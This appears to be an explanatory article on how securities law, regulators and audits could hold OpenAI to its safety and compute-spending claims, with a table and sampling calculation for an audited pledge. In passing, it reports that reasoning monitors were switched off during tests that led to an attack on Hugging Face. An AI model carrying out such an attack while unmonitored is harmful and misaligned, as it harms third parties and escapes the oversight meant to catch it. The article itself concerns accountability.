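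A stock-market listing would reveal more about OpenAI's finances. The company aims to list by 2027. Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, citing safety concerns, Sacra reports. The public prospectus would have to include audited accounts, the main risks to the business, important lawsuits, executives' pay, and large transactions in which directors or executives have an interest, such as the Cerebras contract. From 2027, American accounting rules will require listed companies to split their main cost lines into items such as staff pay and depreciation. Investors could then see how much of the research budget goes to salaries, but not how many of those salaries go to safety researchers.

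False statements in the prospectus would carry more legal risk for OpenAI, because investors who buy shares in the offering can sue the company over a material error without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. If OpenAI wrote there that it spent 10% of its research budget on safety, its lawyers would want evidence for the number and might well advise leaving it out.

US and European regulators can demand information that OpenAI doesn't publish. On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about their safeguards and safety incidents. The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December 2026, Bloomberg reported. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can request documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide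 revenue, or about $390 million based on OpenAI's 2025 revenue. The Act requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, but does not specify how much they must spend. It also has an exemption for research, which some lawyers argue covers tests like the ones that went wrong in July.

### Broad statements and specific promises

American courts treat a statement like "safety is our priority" as opinion or "puffery", sales talk too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. But if OpenAI said that it monitored all its tests while monitors were switched off, an attorney general could show that this factual claim was false. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, so its assurances of constant oversight are a better basis for a lawsuit than its mission statement.

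OpenAI's mission statement is fairly vague, but it still has legal force, because a charity's directors must pursue its stated purpose. However, people disagree about what benefits humanity, and courts give directors wide discretion in how they pursue a charity's purpose. An attorney general would have a strong case if OpenAI's directors took the Foundation's assets for themselves, but a weak one if they spent 3% of the research budget on safety when 10% would have been wiser.

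OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its compute was specific, but it was probably not enforceable as a contract, because the company announced it in a blog post and nobody gave anything in return. A researcher who took a job there because of the pledge might have a claim, but would have to prove that they reasonably relied on it.

Deception law doesn't require a contract, but a prosecutor would have to show that OpenAI misled people when it made the promise, not just that it later broke it. That could mean showing that OpenAI never intended to provide the compute. If OpenAI never budgeted for the pledge, as one former insider's account suggests, the announcement may have been misleading.

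### A spending claim that outsiders could check

OpenAI could make a safety pledge that outsiders can verify, without publishing any secrets about its models. It would need to define safety work, specify the total of which safety gets a share, set a period and name an auditor.

| Requirement | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Research on alignment and catastrophic risks, with monitoring and training from human feedback listed separately | OpenAI can meet the target by relabelling product work |
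| Denominator | All chip-hours that OpenAI used for research during the year, adjusted for the speed of the chips | A share of last year's compute shrinks as the company grows |
| Period | Each calendar year, with totals for every quarter | OpenAI can always say that most of the compute will come later |
| Auditor | An outside firm with access to usage logs and project records | The public has only the company's word |

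The auditor, at least, should see an actual figure for the denominator. If OpenAI doesn't want rivals to know how many chips it has, it could publish only the percentage and have the auditor confirm both numbers behind it.

Checking the definition would take more judgement. Suppose OpenAI reports that 10% of its research compute went to safety. The auditor could draw 300 computing jobs at random from those labelled as safety work, giving larger jobs a proportionally higher chance of selection, and ask technical experts to examine them. If 1% of that compute were mislabelled, the chance of finding no errors would be

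0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

If the experts rejected none of the 300 jobs, that would therefore be good evidence that mislabelling was below about 1%. If they rejected 60, the best estimate of the true share would be 8% instead of 10%. The experts would disagree about some jobs, so the definition needs examples and the auditor should publish the number of disputed cases.

An accounting firm could check the spending totals but would need help from alignment researchers to classify the work. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes OpenAI's rules for its embedded assessors on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication, which OpenAI could adapt for a spending audit. The Foundation's safety committee should choose the auditor, because managers who have to meet a target shouldn't pick the person who checks whether they met it.

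The audit would also have to cover staff and money. It would not show whether the research was good. But the company must already report every year on its progress toward the mission, and an audited figure would fit in that report. The Foundation's board could ask for that figure without waiting for a new law.
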